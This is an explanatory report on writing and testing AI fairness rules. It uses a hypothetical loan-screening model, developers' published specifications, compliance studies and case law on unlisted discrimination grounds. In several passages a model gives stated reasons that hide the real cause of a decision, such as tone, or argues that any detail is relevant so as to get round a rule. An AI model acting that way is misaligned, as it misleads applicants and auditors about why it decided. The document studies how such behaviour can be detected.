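# Specifying and testing AI behaviour against open-ended lists of impermissible reasons

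## Impermissible reasons, proxies and arbitrariness: the basic ideas

An impermissible reason is a consideration that should not influence a given decision, whether or not anyone has written it down. Race is the usual example in lending and hiring. Developers of AI systems, like legislators, try to exclude such reasons by listing them. A closed list forbids only the grounds it names. An open-ended list gives its grounds as examples and adds words such as "or other status" so that further grounds can be included later. A permitted-reasons list instead names the only considerations that may count. Most legal frameworks use open-ended lists, as Foran (2022) points out in *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination*, and they do not explain how to tell what else belongs on them. Testing an AI system against such a list raises the same problem, because the test has to cover reasons that nobody has named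 yet.

### The informal applicant

A hypothetical lender uses a language model to screen applications for small loans. Each application contains a form, with income, debts and repayment history, and a short note explaining what the money is for. The lender's policy forbids the model to use race, sex or religion, but does not mention tone. After some months, the lender notices that the model is less likely to approve applicants who write informally. It approves a plumber who writes "I am requesting $8,000 to replace my van" but refuses another with the same figures who writes "hi, need 8k for a van, old one's dead lol". Researchers have measured effects of writing style on real models.

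Tone may be a legitimate criterion. If informal writers default more often than formal writers with the same income and debts, the lender has a commercial reason to consider tone. Tone may instead be a proxy for something on the list. For example, members of one religious community may have learned English late and write the way they text. Or tone may be a bad reason in its own right, because nobody should be refused a loan for writing informally, even if informal writers do default more often. Repayment records can show whether tone predicts default, and a statistical test can show how much the notes reveal about religion, but neither can settle whether tone ought to count.

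In this report, a protected trait is a characteristic that a law or policy names as a forbidden ground, such as race, sex or religion. A proxy is a seemingly neutral feature that carries information about a protected trait and can stand in for it, as a first name can for sex. Proxies vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* describes an employer who fires everyone under 5′10″ in an imaginary world where all women are below that height and all men are above it. The rule doesn't mention sex but sorts people exactly by sex, and philosophers dispute whether it is direct discrimination, indirect discrimination or something else. Informal writing is a much less exact proxy, since some people in every group write informally.

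### Cause, stated reason and justification

The cause of the refusal of the plumber's application is whatever made the difference to the decision. The stated reason is the explanation that the model or the lender gives. A justification is a consideration that would support a refusal, whether or not it influenced this one. All three can differ in the same case. The model may write that the plumber's income looks unstable when the tone of the note made the difference, and the plumber may also have debts that would have led a careful loan officer to refuse.

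Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It counts as stated reasons, which may or may not match the actual cause of the decision. An unverbalized bias is a factor that shifts a model's decisions without appearing as a justification in the chain of thought.

To look for the cause, a tester can build a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one case that differ only in the detail under test. Here that means keeping every figure on the form and rewriting only the note. If the decision changes, the pair is discordant, and tone made the difference for that application. If the model's answers vary at random, the tester has to run each version many times. Lawyers reason similarly. Foran quotes the British judge Lord Goff, who would ask whether the complainant would have received the same treatment but for his or her sex. Lord Goff wanted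 to avoid complicated inquiries into intention and motive, and this makes the test attractive for software.

The but-for test has a known weakness: it can miss an impermissible reason when another reason would have led to the same decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an employer who fires a woman for being a woman, when a higher manager would have fired her anyway for leaking trade secrets. Her sex is not a but-for cause, though most people would still call the firing sex discrimination. Similarly, a model that would refuse the plumber for tone alone or debt alone refuses both versions of the note, so comparing its responses doesn't reveal the impermissible reason.

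A harder problem, which the encyclopedia credits to the philosopher Lily Hu, is what to hold fixed. Suppose the tester wants to know about the effect of religion, not tone. Changing one word on the form but not the note may show no effect. But Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describes a more demanding comparison, in which a woman should get the classification she would have got had she been born a man. Similarly, a plumber born into another religious community might have gone to a different school and written a different note. Whether the tester should let the note change depends on whether penalising that way of writing already amounts to penalising religion, which was the point in dispute.

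The screening model could come to prefer polished writing without anybody choosing it. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a separate model that scores answers and so shapes what the trained model learns to prefer. If the reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers that favoured formal writers, the screening model could learn to favour them too, without any instruction to do so.

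### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American lawyers call decisions that use a forbidden ground "disparate treatment". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes the fair lending rules, and its *Comment for 1002.6* describes disparate treatment as discrimination "on a prohibited basis" in any aspect of a credit transaction. It would be disparate treatment if a model marked an applicant down because the note mentioned a mosque.

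Disparate impact means unequal results from a neutral rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma, in a place where fewer Black than white people have finished high school. Unequal results are not normally enough for liability. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes disparate-impact liability as a ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Under such a ban, the lender would have to show a legitimate business reason for using tone in the decision.

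A lender who chose tone because it would screen out a religious minority would, by contrast, be deliberately using it as a proxy for religion. In their textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan treat the deliberate use of a proxy as no less objectionable than open use of the trait. They add that unequal outcomes are worth checking partly because they can expose such hidden intent.

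US federal credit law has recently moved away from disparate impact. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the change. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, that removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The amended commentary, which keeps an exception for some facially neutral practices, took effect on 21 July, according to the Federal Reserve's edition of the *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, with the NCLC among their lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that this was the second such suit. If the rule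 stands, a lender whose model refuses informal writers will not be liable under the Act merely because one religious group does worse.

### Three senses of arbitrariness

A person who calls a refusal arbitrary may mean that the lender decided for a wrong reason, decided for no reason, or treated similar cases differently. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach may apply this rule consistently, but sneaker colour is still a wrong reason because it does nothing to help the team win. Tone would be arbitrary in this sense if it had no connection with repayment.

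Someone who decides by coin toss has no reason for choosing one option over the other. A lender with more good applicants than it can fund might have software choose among them by lottery. No fact about the rejected applicants would then explain why they were rejected, although the lender might have a good reason for holding a lottery.

Lending decisions are inconsistent when two identical applications get different answers from different loan officers, or from the same officer on different days. A single language model can also be inconsistent, because developers commonly let it choose its words partly at random. If the same application is submitted twice, the model may approve it the first time and refuse it the second.

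Correcting one of these faults can leave another in place. Software that does not change treats identical files identically, but it would also apply a sneaker rule to every runner. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* objects to inconsistency because it treats similar people differently and stops them planning their lives around a known standard, and to baseless criteria because they show a lack of respect for people who have a great deal at stake. Governments often have a legal duty to act on a rational basis, but private companies generally do not, on the theory that competitors will drive out a firm that turns good customers away.

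Arbitrariness and discrimination can also occur without each other, as two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate. An employer who hires by coin toss acts arbitrarily but does not discriminate. A restaurateur who refuses to hire people of a certain race because his racist customers would leave is discriminating, even though he is acting rationally in pursuit of profit. So even if an audit found that all the lender's criteria helped predict repayment, the lender could still be discriminating.

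### Why some reasons are wrongful

In its most basic sense, discrimination means disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Lenders do this to people with bad repayment records, and few object. Philosophers disagree about what makes some cases wrong.

Perhaps the most common answer, according to *Relative notions of fairness*, is that race and sex are irrelevant because they have little or no bearing on whether someone can do a job or repay a loan. A related complaint is that the decision relies on a cruder generalisation than it needs to. A fire department that excludes women because they are on average less strong could give every applicant a fitness test instead, and a lender with a repayment history on file has little need to guess from a note. Binns reports the philosopher Frederick Schauer's caution that a test score is a generalisation too, since some people who do badly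 on the test would do well in the job. So the complaint can only be about crude generalisation, and a statistical model that generalises accurately might escape it. The restaurateur's case is the main difficulty for the irrelevance view, because race was relevant to his profits.

Eidelson (2015) argues that the wrong of discrimination lies in disrespect for the people a decision disfavours. Suppose an employer fires a woman out of sexism, nobody ever discovers the concealed motive, and she soon finds a better-paid job. She has suffered no lasting harm, yet the dismissal still seems wrong. Eidelson's explanation is that the employer gave her interests less weight because of her sex, which was no reason to do so. This account is hard to apply to software. As Binns observes, a program presumably feels no contempt, so the fault has to lie with people who built in a bias or negligently overlooked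 one. In the lending example, we would therefore examine the conduct of the lender who saw the figures on tone and did nothing.

Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong because of what it expresses. On this view, firing women for being women demeans them, whatever the employer privately thinks, while firing people for the number of syllables in their surname would be odd but not demeaning, because syllables have no history of contempt attached to them. Hellman also holds that one person can demean another only if they have power over them, as a lender does over an applicant. Hellman's view fits software better than Eidelson's does, since a refusal can carry a demeaning message with no demeaning thought behind it. Eidelson doubts that social meaning matters by itself, since a tourist who utters a slur in ignorance and harms nobody has broken a convention but perhaps done nothing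 worse.

Other philosophers, including Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson, hold that discrimination is wrong largely because many small acts together keep the worst-off groups where they are. *Relative notions of fairness* makes a similar point about left-handed people. One employer who rejects them is merely irrational, but if they were denied jobs, credit and housing everywhere, handedness would deserve the concern now given to race. Loan applicants who write informally could face similarly widespread rejection if most lenders bought the same screening model. But it is hard to hold any single lender responsible when its contribution is tiny, and this view doesn't easily explain why the woman's dismissal was wrong, since she lost nothing by it.

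These accounts disagree about the plumber. If tone does predict default, and informal writers come mostly from a minority whose schools the state neglected for decades, there is no objection to the refusal on the irrelevance view but a strong one on the group-disadvantage view. Hellman also argues for the second verdict on the grounds that a decision which builds on the effects of past discrimination compounds the injustice. Whether the refusal also demeans would depend on the style, since refusing people for a despised dialect is more likely to demean them than refusing them for missing capital letters. On Eidelson's account, the verdict would depend on how the lender weighed these applicants' interests. If instead tone predicts nothing and informal writers are spread evenly across every group, the irrelevance objection is decisive and there is no group-disadvantage objection.

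The lender could add "writing style" to its list, but it would need one of these accounts to justify the entry and another to explain why a publisher hiring a copywriter may judge style freely. No single account explains the existing lists either. Lack of control over a trait, another popular explanation, covers race but not religion, which people can change. Foran argues that a ground merits legal protection if the characteristic is both generally morally irrelevant and subject to widespread attitudes that treat those who have it as unequal. Under these conditions, the plumber's case would depend on how people regard those who write informally, which the lender cannot learn from its repayment records. Courts apply their own tests to new grounds.

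## How AI developers word the prohibition

The lender with the loan-screening model can write its own policy, but the model already has rules from its developer. Several large developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. These are good evidence of the developer's intentions but only weak evidence of how a model will handle a plumber's application. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. It said the same a year later, when it published a reorganised version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

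Publishing a rule lets outsiders hold a model to it. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that people need to know how and why an AI system treats them as it does before they can question that treatment. But the rule must be precise enough for outsiders to tell when a model has broken it.

### OpenAI's fairness rule

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. The December 2025 and August 2026 entries in its *Model Release Notes* cover topics such as conversations with teenagers and handling false premises, but do not mention fairness. OpenAI made a larger revision on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim was to help models use good judgement where their instructions do not address a situation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates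 Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule headed "Uphold fairness", which combines several ways of wording a prohibition. It first sets a general standard that the model should be fair by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". It then gives a partial list of irrelevant details, saying that when the model helps users make decisions, it should not discriminate or show preference because of demographic details or protected traits. OpenAI makes an exception where the law or the context requires otherwise, such as age limits on a service. The model should also apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations. OpenAI placed the rule at "root" level, the highest in its chain of command, so neither businesses that build on the model nor users can switch it off.

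Under the rule, a demographic detail may count only if the law or the context *requires* it, but any other detail may count if it is relevant. Suppose the lender's records show that informal writers default slightly more often. Tone then looks relevant, and nothing in the rule clearly excludes it, although the same statistical link between religion and default would not be enough to let religion count. The rule also doesn't mention proxies, so a model could follow its wording and still mark down a religious community for its members' tone.

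OpenAI could answer that this reading defeats the purpose of the rule. Under the chain of command, an instruction has no force if it conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher-level one. A lender's instruction to prefer formal writers would therefore have no force if it was meant to screen out a minority. Mowshowitz also reports that the October 2026 text has a new note against circumventing restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which a reader could extend to proxies. Neither provision helps much when the lender has no such purpose and the model has picked up a preference for polished prose.

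The rule also doesn't specify who decides what is relevant. OpenAI aims to give developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose to competitors. That latitude might allow the lender to declare tone relevant. But if developers could make any detail relevant this way, a root-level ban on irrelevant details would prohibit little.

### Mike, Maria and the rabbi

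OpenAI illustrates the fairness rule with an example. A user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem from 1 to 5, gives the student's name as Mike, and gets a 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. Another 5 complies with the rule, but a 4.5 violates it because only the name differs. The two requests form a counterfactual pair, and a tester can check the result without knowing the model's reasons.

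Even with repeated runs, a test that uses a flawless proof may miss a bias that would lower Maria's score by half a point on a messy one, because the model has little discretion when every step is right. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 have overdetermined answers, so they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

A harder example would keep the name the same but write one proof in textbook English and the other in the style of a text message. Teachers would probably disagree about that pair, because clear writing is part of a good proof but it is less obvious that correct capitalization is.

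The exception for context matters too, because some decisions ought to distinguish between groups. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gives the example of a model claiming that Jewish and Christian applicants deserve equal consideration for a job as a rabbi. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* reports that models rarely scored above 0.75 in tests of whether they recognise such cases. A score of 0.75 means that a model wrongly treated different groups the same in a quarter of cases. Prompts that told models to ignore protected characteristics made them worse at this. A developer who deleted the exception to simplify the rule would therefore risk more such errors.

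### What "etc." covers

Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI forbids hateful content aimed at protected groups, which it lists as "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." The "etc." makes the list open-ended, like legal lists that end in "other status". OpenAI does not define what else belongs on the list, but some of its examples give an idea.

In one OpenAI example, a user wants a classified ad for a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn and adds "No white people". The model should write the ad without the exclusion and explain that including it would be discriminatory. In another, the user makes the same request but adds "No parents". The model should include that exclusion, and refusing counts as a violation. In a third, a short, balding professor asks for a roast. The model should joke about the professor's height and hair, which OpenAI labels "non-protected characteristics".

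OpenAI evidently does not intend "etc." to cover every group that a user might want to exclude or mock, but it does not explain why it excludes parents. One possible reason is that having children may be relevant to sharing a two-bedroom apartment. Another is that parents have no history of being held in contempt comparable to racism, which would matter on Hellman's account of discrimination. OpenAI may also have had legally protected traits in mind, but this explanation fits less well because the federal Fair Housing Act protects families with children. However, a federal appeals court held in 2012 that the Act does not govern the choice of a roommate.

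The explanations lead to different answers for other exclusions, such as an ad that says "No strong accents". Some people would find an accent relevant to living together, while others would see a proxy for national origin and a familiar form of contempt. OpenAI's list does not include accent, and the two roommate examples do not settle whether the model should write that ad.

The ads also differ from the loan in who makes the choice. The user has already decided to exclude parents, and the model only words that decision. With Mike and Maria, the model makes the judgement. So the "No parents" example does not show that a model may mark parents down when scoring loan applications. The fairness rule would apply there, and parenthood could well count as a demographic detail. A lender who openly instructs the model to prefer formal writers resembles the person looking for a roommate. If the model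 develops that preference without instructions, the case is closer to the biased grading of Maria's proof.

One of the Spec's opening principles has no list of impermissible reasons. In it, OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". This might cover a screening model that most lenders share, but the principle does not define "targeted" or "scaled", so a tester would have to define them.

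### Anthropic's argument for judgement

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic argued for relying mainly on good values and judgement instead of strict rules. It granted that rules let people see in advance what a model should do, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. But it said that rules cannot anticipate every situation and that following them rigidly may defeat their purpose.

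Another reason Anthropic gave is that a model trained on a narrow rule may generalize broadly from it. Its example was a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this is not in the person's interest. A model trained on that rule might come to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. By the same reasoning, a model trained only to "ignore race, sex and religion" might learn to treat fairness as a matter of avoiding certain words. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on general principles avoids this.

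Anthropic acknowledged that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. This is a serious drawback for the loan applicants, because a tester who finds that the model rejects people who write informally cannot point to a specific rule it has broken, and can only argue that someone with good judgement would have decided otherwise. Anthropic accepted that firm rules make more sense where errors would have severe consequences or where judgement may not be robust enough. Its short list of absolute prohibitions includes helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, but does not include discrimination.

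Discrimination does appear among the user protections that operators, the businesses that deploy Claude, cannot remove. Claude should refuse to facilitate illegal actions against users, such as illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics. The law determines which characteristics are protected, so the protection grows when a legislature or court adds one and shrinks when a regulator narrows what counts as illegal, as the CFPB did for credit in 2026. The protection also covers only users, and a plumber whose application reaches the model in a batch of files may not be one. The plumber would then depend on more general parts of the constitution, such as the inclusion of fairness among the many values that Claude should weigh.

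Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks that if anything the contrast grew in October 2026. But in a passage of the new Spec that he quotes, OpenAI warns that a purely literal model fails in cases that people did not fully anticipate, and that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. In the lender's case, a literal model would allow tone as a criterion because nobody had forbidden it, while a model with more confidence in its own judgement might reject a criterion that the lender had good repayment data to support.

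### Three ways to write the lender's policy

The lender could add its own instructions in any of the following forms:

- **Closed list:** "Do not consider race, sex or religion."
- **Open-ended list with a general standard:** "Ignore details that are irrelevant to repayment, such as race, sex or religion."
- **Permitted-reasons list:** "Consider only income, debts and repayment history."

Under the closed list, the model may use tone and postcode, since neither is on it. The open-ended list excludes tone only if tone is irrelevant to repayment, which somebody has to determine. The permitted-reasons list excludes tone whether or not it predicts default, and whether or not anyone at the lender thought about it. It also excludes good reasons that nobody foresaw. If the plumber's note mentions a signed contract for a year's work, a model that follows the list strictly has to ignore the contract.

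A closed list is the easiest to turn into a test plan. With 500 past applications and three forbidden grounds, a tester who builds one counterfactual pair for each application and ground is finished after 1,500 pairs. People may still dispute what to hold fixed when religion changes, but the number of grounds is known. Testing against the open-ended list has no natural end, because there is always another detail to try. When a pair is discordant, the tester must also show that the detail that changed the decision, such as tone, was irrelevant.

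Under the permitted-reasons list, any two applications with the same income, debts and repayment history should get the same answer. If they do not, the model has either broken the policy or answered inconsistently, and repeated runs can show which. The tester does not have to argue about whether a detail is relevant, or even know which detail made the difference. The tester still has to think of what to vary, and one who never varies the tone of the notes will not discover that tone matters. The lender can avoid much of this work by not giving the model the notes.

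Each wording can also be evaded in a different way. A model can comply with the closed list and use a proxy instead. Under the open-ended list, it can argue that a detail is relevant, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any detail. A permitted-reasons list can be evaded through vague entries. If the lender adds "clarity of purpose" to its three criteria, the model can consider tone again under that heading. The permitted reasons may themselves be proxies, as income is for sex wherever women earn less than men. But the lender has to choose them in advance, so a critic can object to the list before the model refuses anyone.

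A permitted-reasons list suits a narrow task, such as scoring small loans or marking proofs against a rubric. It works badly for a general-purpose chatbot because no developer could write down every legitimate consideration for every request, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic a practical reason to use general standards. The two approaches can also be combined. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a lender can put a permitted-reasons list in its own instructions, and the root-level fairness rule still takes precedence.

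### How closely models follow these documents

By the time it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had begun assembling prompts to test how well its models follow each principle in the Spec. Outside researchers have since run larger comparisons. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built an automated audit that divides a developer's document into separate statements, generates prompts aimed at each one, and uses a model to judge whether the answers comply. They checked whether the document, the model's answers and the verdicts of the developer's own models agreed. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, they found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

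Using a developer's own model as the judge makes a failure hard to dismiss, since the developer cannot blame a rival's interpretation of its rules. A pass is less reassuring. If the judge and the model that scores a proof both treat informal writing as a sign of weak reasoning, the judge will not flag a low mark given for informal writing.

Some failures come from the wording of a specification rather than from the model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for places where model specifications give no single answer. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to trade off one legitimate value against another, collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially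 in more than 70,000 scenarios.

The researchers reasoned that models trained to follow similar principles should agree where those principles are clear. To check this, they tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios with high disagreement as in the others. The three models judging compliance often disagreed, with a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of these disagreements arose from different readings of the same passage, since a judge could treat an answer as a violation of a principle or as a proper use of an exception to it.

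The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them, so the compliance figures are weak evidence about current systems. Even with newer models, the method can miss unlisted reasons, because disagreement between models reveals unclear wording only where they interpret it differently. If all twelve models had learned to mark down the plumber's note, they would have agreed, and the rules would have seemed clear in that scenario.

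## How discrimination law decides whether an unlisted ground counts

OpenAI's Model Spec uses "etc." in its list of protected groups, so readers have to guess which other groups it protects. Legislators and treaty drafters have also written open-ended lists into discrimination law, and judges have spent decades deciding which unlisted grounds count. Their answers vary between legal systems. A Finnish tribunal held in 2018 that a lender had discriminated partly by place of residence, whereas Canada's Supreme Court has said that an ordinary choice of where to live is not a protected ground. Judges have to explain such rulings, and their reasons show what they think the listed grounds have in common.

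### Closed lists

The European Union's equality directives, which member states must write into national law, use closed lists. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe the four main ones. One prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in many areas of life. Two prohibit sex discrimination, one at work and the other in the supply of goods and services. The fourth covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. A lender whose model gives lower scores to members of a religious community would therefore breach none of the four unless the community was also an ethnic group. National law might still forbid it.

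The Danish municipality of Billund dismissed Karsten Kaltoft, a childminder, in 2010, and he believed the reason was his obesity. The EU's employment directive does not mention obesity. In 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination for obesity and that judges may not extend the directive's list by analogy. Kaltoft could still win if his obesity amounted to a disability, a question the Court left to the Danish judges.

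Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, treats the ruling as one of several in which the Court refused to add a ground. The Court had already declined to treat sickness as a new ground. In *Parris* (2016) it declined to combine age and sexual orientation. The claimant's pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension to his partner only if the couple had formed a civil partnership before he turned 60, and at that time the law did not let them. The Court held that if a rule discriminates on neither ground, combining the two does not create a further one. It was more generous in *Coleman* (2008), where it protected an employee whose employer had treated her badly because her child was disabled. That ruling let more people rely on the ground of disability without adding a ground to the list.

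Changing the list is up to politicians, and it is difficult. Equinet's *Expanding the List of Protected Grounds within Anti-Discrimination Law in the EU* points out that the treaty article behind the directives names only six grounds, and governments must agree unanimously before they legislate under it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius see advantages in this arrangement, because a legislature has more democratic authority than a court and a business can read a closed list and know what it may not do.

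The disadvantage of a closed list shows up when software finds a criterion that no legislator thought of. Some Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. Under a closed list, a driver who objects has to connect the letter with a listed ground, for example by showing that the surcharge falls mainly on one ethnic group. If there is no such connection, the driver has no case, however odd the criterion.

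### "Other status" in Europe

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law, bans discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race, religion, property or birth, and ends its list with "or other status". Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also uses the phrase "any ground such as" and includes some newer grounds, such as genetic features and disability. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call these open-ended lists "semi-closed", because a court can compare a new ground with the named examples. They distinguish such lists from provisions that name no grounds, such as the Charter's Article 20, under which everyone is equal before the law.

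Courts have disagreed about how closely an unlisted ground must resemble the listed ones. The European Court of Human Rights said in *Kjeldsen* (1976) that a status is a personal characteristic by which people or groups can be told apart. Taken literally, that covers almost anything. The British judge Lord Steyn, quoted by the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, objected in 2004 that the grounds cannot be unlimited, because the Convention's drafters would then have had no need to write "other status".

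Clift, the applicant in *Clift v The United Kingdom*, was serving 18 years for crimes including attempted murder. The Parole Board recommended his early release, but the Secretary of State refused. The minister would have had no power to refuse if Clift had been serving less than 15 years or a life sentence. Clift argued that the law discriminated against him as a person sentenced to a fixed term of 15 years or more. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Right to Equality*, the British government replied that such a category had nothing to do with a person's innate character. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with the government that Clift had no relevant status.

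The Strasbourg court disagreed in 2010. It accepted that a long fixed sentence gave Clift a status and found no objective justification for treating him differently. It later repeated in *Khamtokhu v Russia* that the list is illustrative and that "other status" is not limited to innate or inherent characteristics.

British judges have since followed this approach with some reservations. In *Stott* (2018), another case about prisoners, Lady Black said a court should keep the listed grounds in mind but need not insist that a new one be of the same kind. The barristers' chambers 11KBW reports that she thought the grounds were "not open-ended" but should be given "a generous meaning". Most of the judges accepted that Stott's type of sentence gave him a status, though he lost on other points. In *A and B v Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority* (2021), the Supreme Court added that a status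 must be more than a description of the treatment the claimant complains about. It does not need any social or legal importance outside the case.

That last point matters for software. "Applicants who write informally" describes the people, whereas "applicants whom the model scored below 600" merely describes the refusal. It does not matter that nobody had thought of informal writers as a group before.

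Once a court recognises a characteristic as a status, it must still decide whether the difference in treatment was justified. In a 2008 case, the court accepted that a homeless man had a status, but he still lost. Lord Walker compared personal characteristics to concentric circles, with inborn ones such as sex near the centre. The further out a characteristic lies, the easier it is to justify a decision that relies on it. The Strasbourg court similarly demands "very weighty" reasons for distinctions by sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and accepts more ordinary reasons for other distinctions.

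Both European provisions also have a narrow reach, so an applicant for an $8,000 loan would have trouble using either. Article 14 applies only in connection with another Convention right, such as Clift's right to liberty. Claimants in Strasbourg bring their cases against states, so they can complain that a state failed to protect them from a company, but they cannot sue the company there. Article 21 applies only in situations governed by EU law.

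### Identity in Canada, dignity in South Africa

Section 15 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, prohibits discrimination "in particular" on grounds such as race, sex and disability. Courts can add other grounds, which they call analogous grounds. The leading test comes from *Corbiere* (1999). In that case, members of the Batchewana band, a First Nations community in Ontario, could not vote in band elections if they lived off the reserve. The Supreme Court asked whether their status as off-reserve members resembled the listed grounds. In its view, the listed grounds often lead to stereotyped decisions and concern something a person either cannot change or can change "only at unacceptable cost to personal identity".

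The Court held that the off-reserve members met this test. Many of them had not freely chosen to leave, and for an Indigenous person the decision to live on or off a reserve is central to belonging to the community. The Court distinguished this from the ordinary decisions that other Canadians make about where to live. It also held that once an analogous ground is recognised, later claimants do not have to prove it again. This gives Canadian rulings a more lasting effect than a finding about one class of British prisoner. But the Charter binds governments, while private lenders are governed by provincial or federal human rights statutes, most of which contain closed lists. *Equality in Canada* (2020) criticises the whole approach because claimants have to fit their identity into a recognised category to deserve protection.

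In *Harksen v Lane* (1997), South Africa's Constitutional Court held that treating people differently on an unlisted ground is discrimination if the ground is based on attributes that could impair people's fundamental dignity, or affect them in a comparably serious way. When Mrs Harksen's husband became insolvent, the law placed her property in the hands of the officials managing his debts, and she had to prove that it was hers. The constitution did not list marriage to an insolvent person as a ground, but the Court found that the ground met this test, so the law discriminated against her. A majority then held that the discrimination was not unfair, partly because the law protected creditors. Under *Harksen*, courts presume that discrimination on a listed ground is unfair, but a person who relies on an unlisted ground has to prove the unfairness.

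Three years later the South African parliament wrote a broader version into its Equality Act, which also binds private parties. Under the Act, an unlisted ground counts if discrimination on that ground does at least one of the following:

- it causes or perpetuates systemic disadvantage
- it undermines human dignity
- it seriously harms the equal enjoyment of a person's rights and freedoms, in a way comparable to discrimination on a listed ground.

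The Act lets a claimant rely on the effects of the discrimination, whereas under *Corbiere* the court must consider the nature of the characteristic. In 2018 an equality court in the Western Cape used the Act to recognise poverty as a ground, finding that the police had assigned officers in a way that disadvantaged poor and Black neighbourhoods. Poverty would be harder to fit into the Canadian formula, because few people think it wrong to expect poor people to want more money.

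### What a new ground should have in common with the old ones

Judges have drawn on several theories at once, and scholars have tried to work out which of them explains the lists. The oldest is immutability, the idea that it is unfair to penalise people for what they cannot help. The Strasbourg court still gives it some weight. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a 2011 ruling in which the court treated immigration status as partly a matter of choice, and therefore easier to justify as a criterion than nationality.

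Foran argues that immutability is neither necessary for protection, as religion shows, nor sufficient, since the law does not protect height or natural hair colour. The Canadian formula covers religion by including characteristics people should not *have* to change, but Foran thinks this assumes the answer. Some people build their identity around a football club or a star sign. If a court protects religion but not those identities, something other than their importance to the person must explain the difference.

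Foran also rejects the legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan's view that a characteristic qualifies only if it marks out at least one group as substantially worse off than another. Khaitan's condition explains why race is on the list. But Foran objects that most laws protect white people and men from discrimination too, which would be strange if their only purpose were to close the gap between groups. Khaitan answers that the law needs to appear even-handed. Foran replies that this doesn't explain why unequal protection would look bad.

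That leaves Foran's own two conditions, general moral irrelevance and the kind of social salience that comes with widespread attitudes of inequality. He means that the characteristic is irrelevant to how much a person's interests should count, so race qualifies even where it affects profits, as it did for the restaurateur with racist customers. To recognise a ground, Foran suggests imagining cases like this, where there is a practical reason to use the characteristic, and asking whether using it would generally still be wrong. Race passes this test, but strength fails because a fire service may require it.

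A developer could put the same question to people before releasing a model. Suppose informal writers default slightly more often. If most people would then accept a lender's use of tone, tone is probably not a ground in Foran's sense. If they would still object to marking applicants down for a regional dialect, dialect is a better candidate. The answers would depend on whom the developer asked, and a despised minority might be outvoted.

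Software creates a more basic problem for this theory, because a model can disadvantage people whom nobody despises. Wachter describes two sorts of "algorithmic group". Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others have no name and no meaning to a human observer, such as people whose mouse movements follow a certain pattern. She assumes that membership is unrelated to race, sex or any other protected trait, since otherwise existing law might apply. She considers the usual reasons for protecting a group, including immutability, irrelevance, historical oppression and social salience, and concludes that algorithmic groups typically do not qualify.

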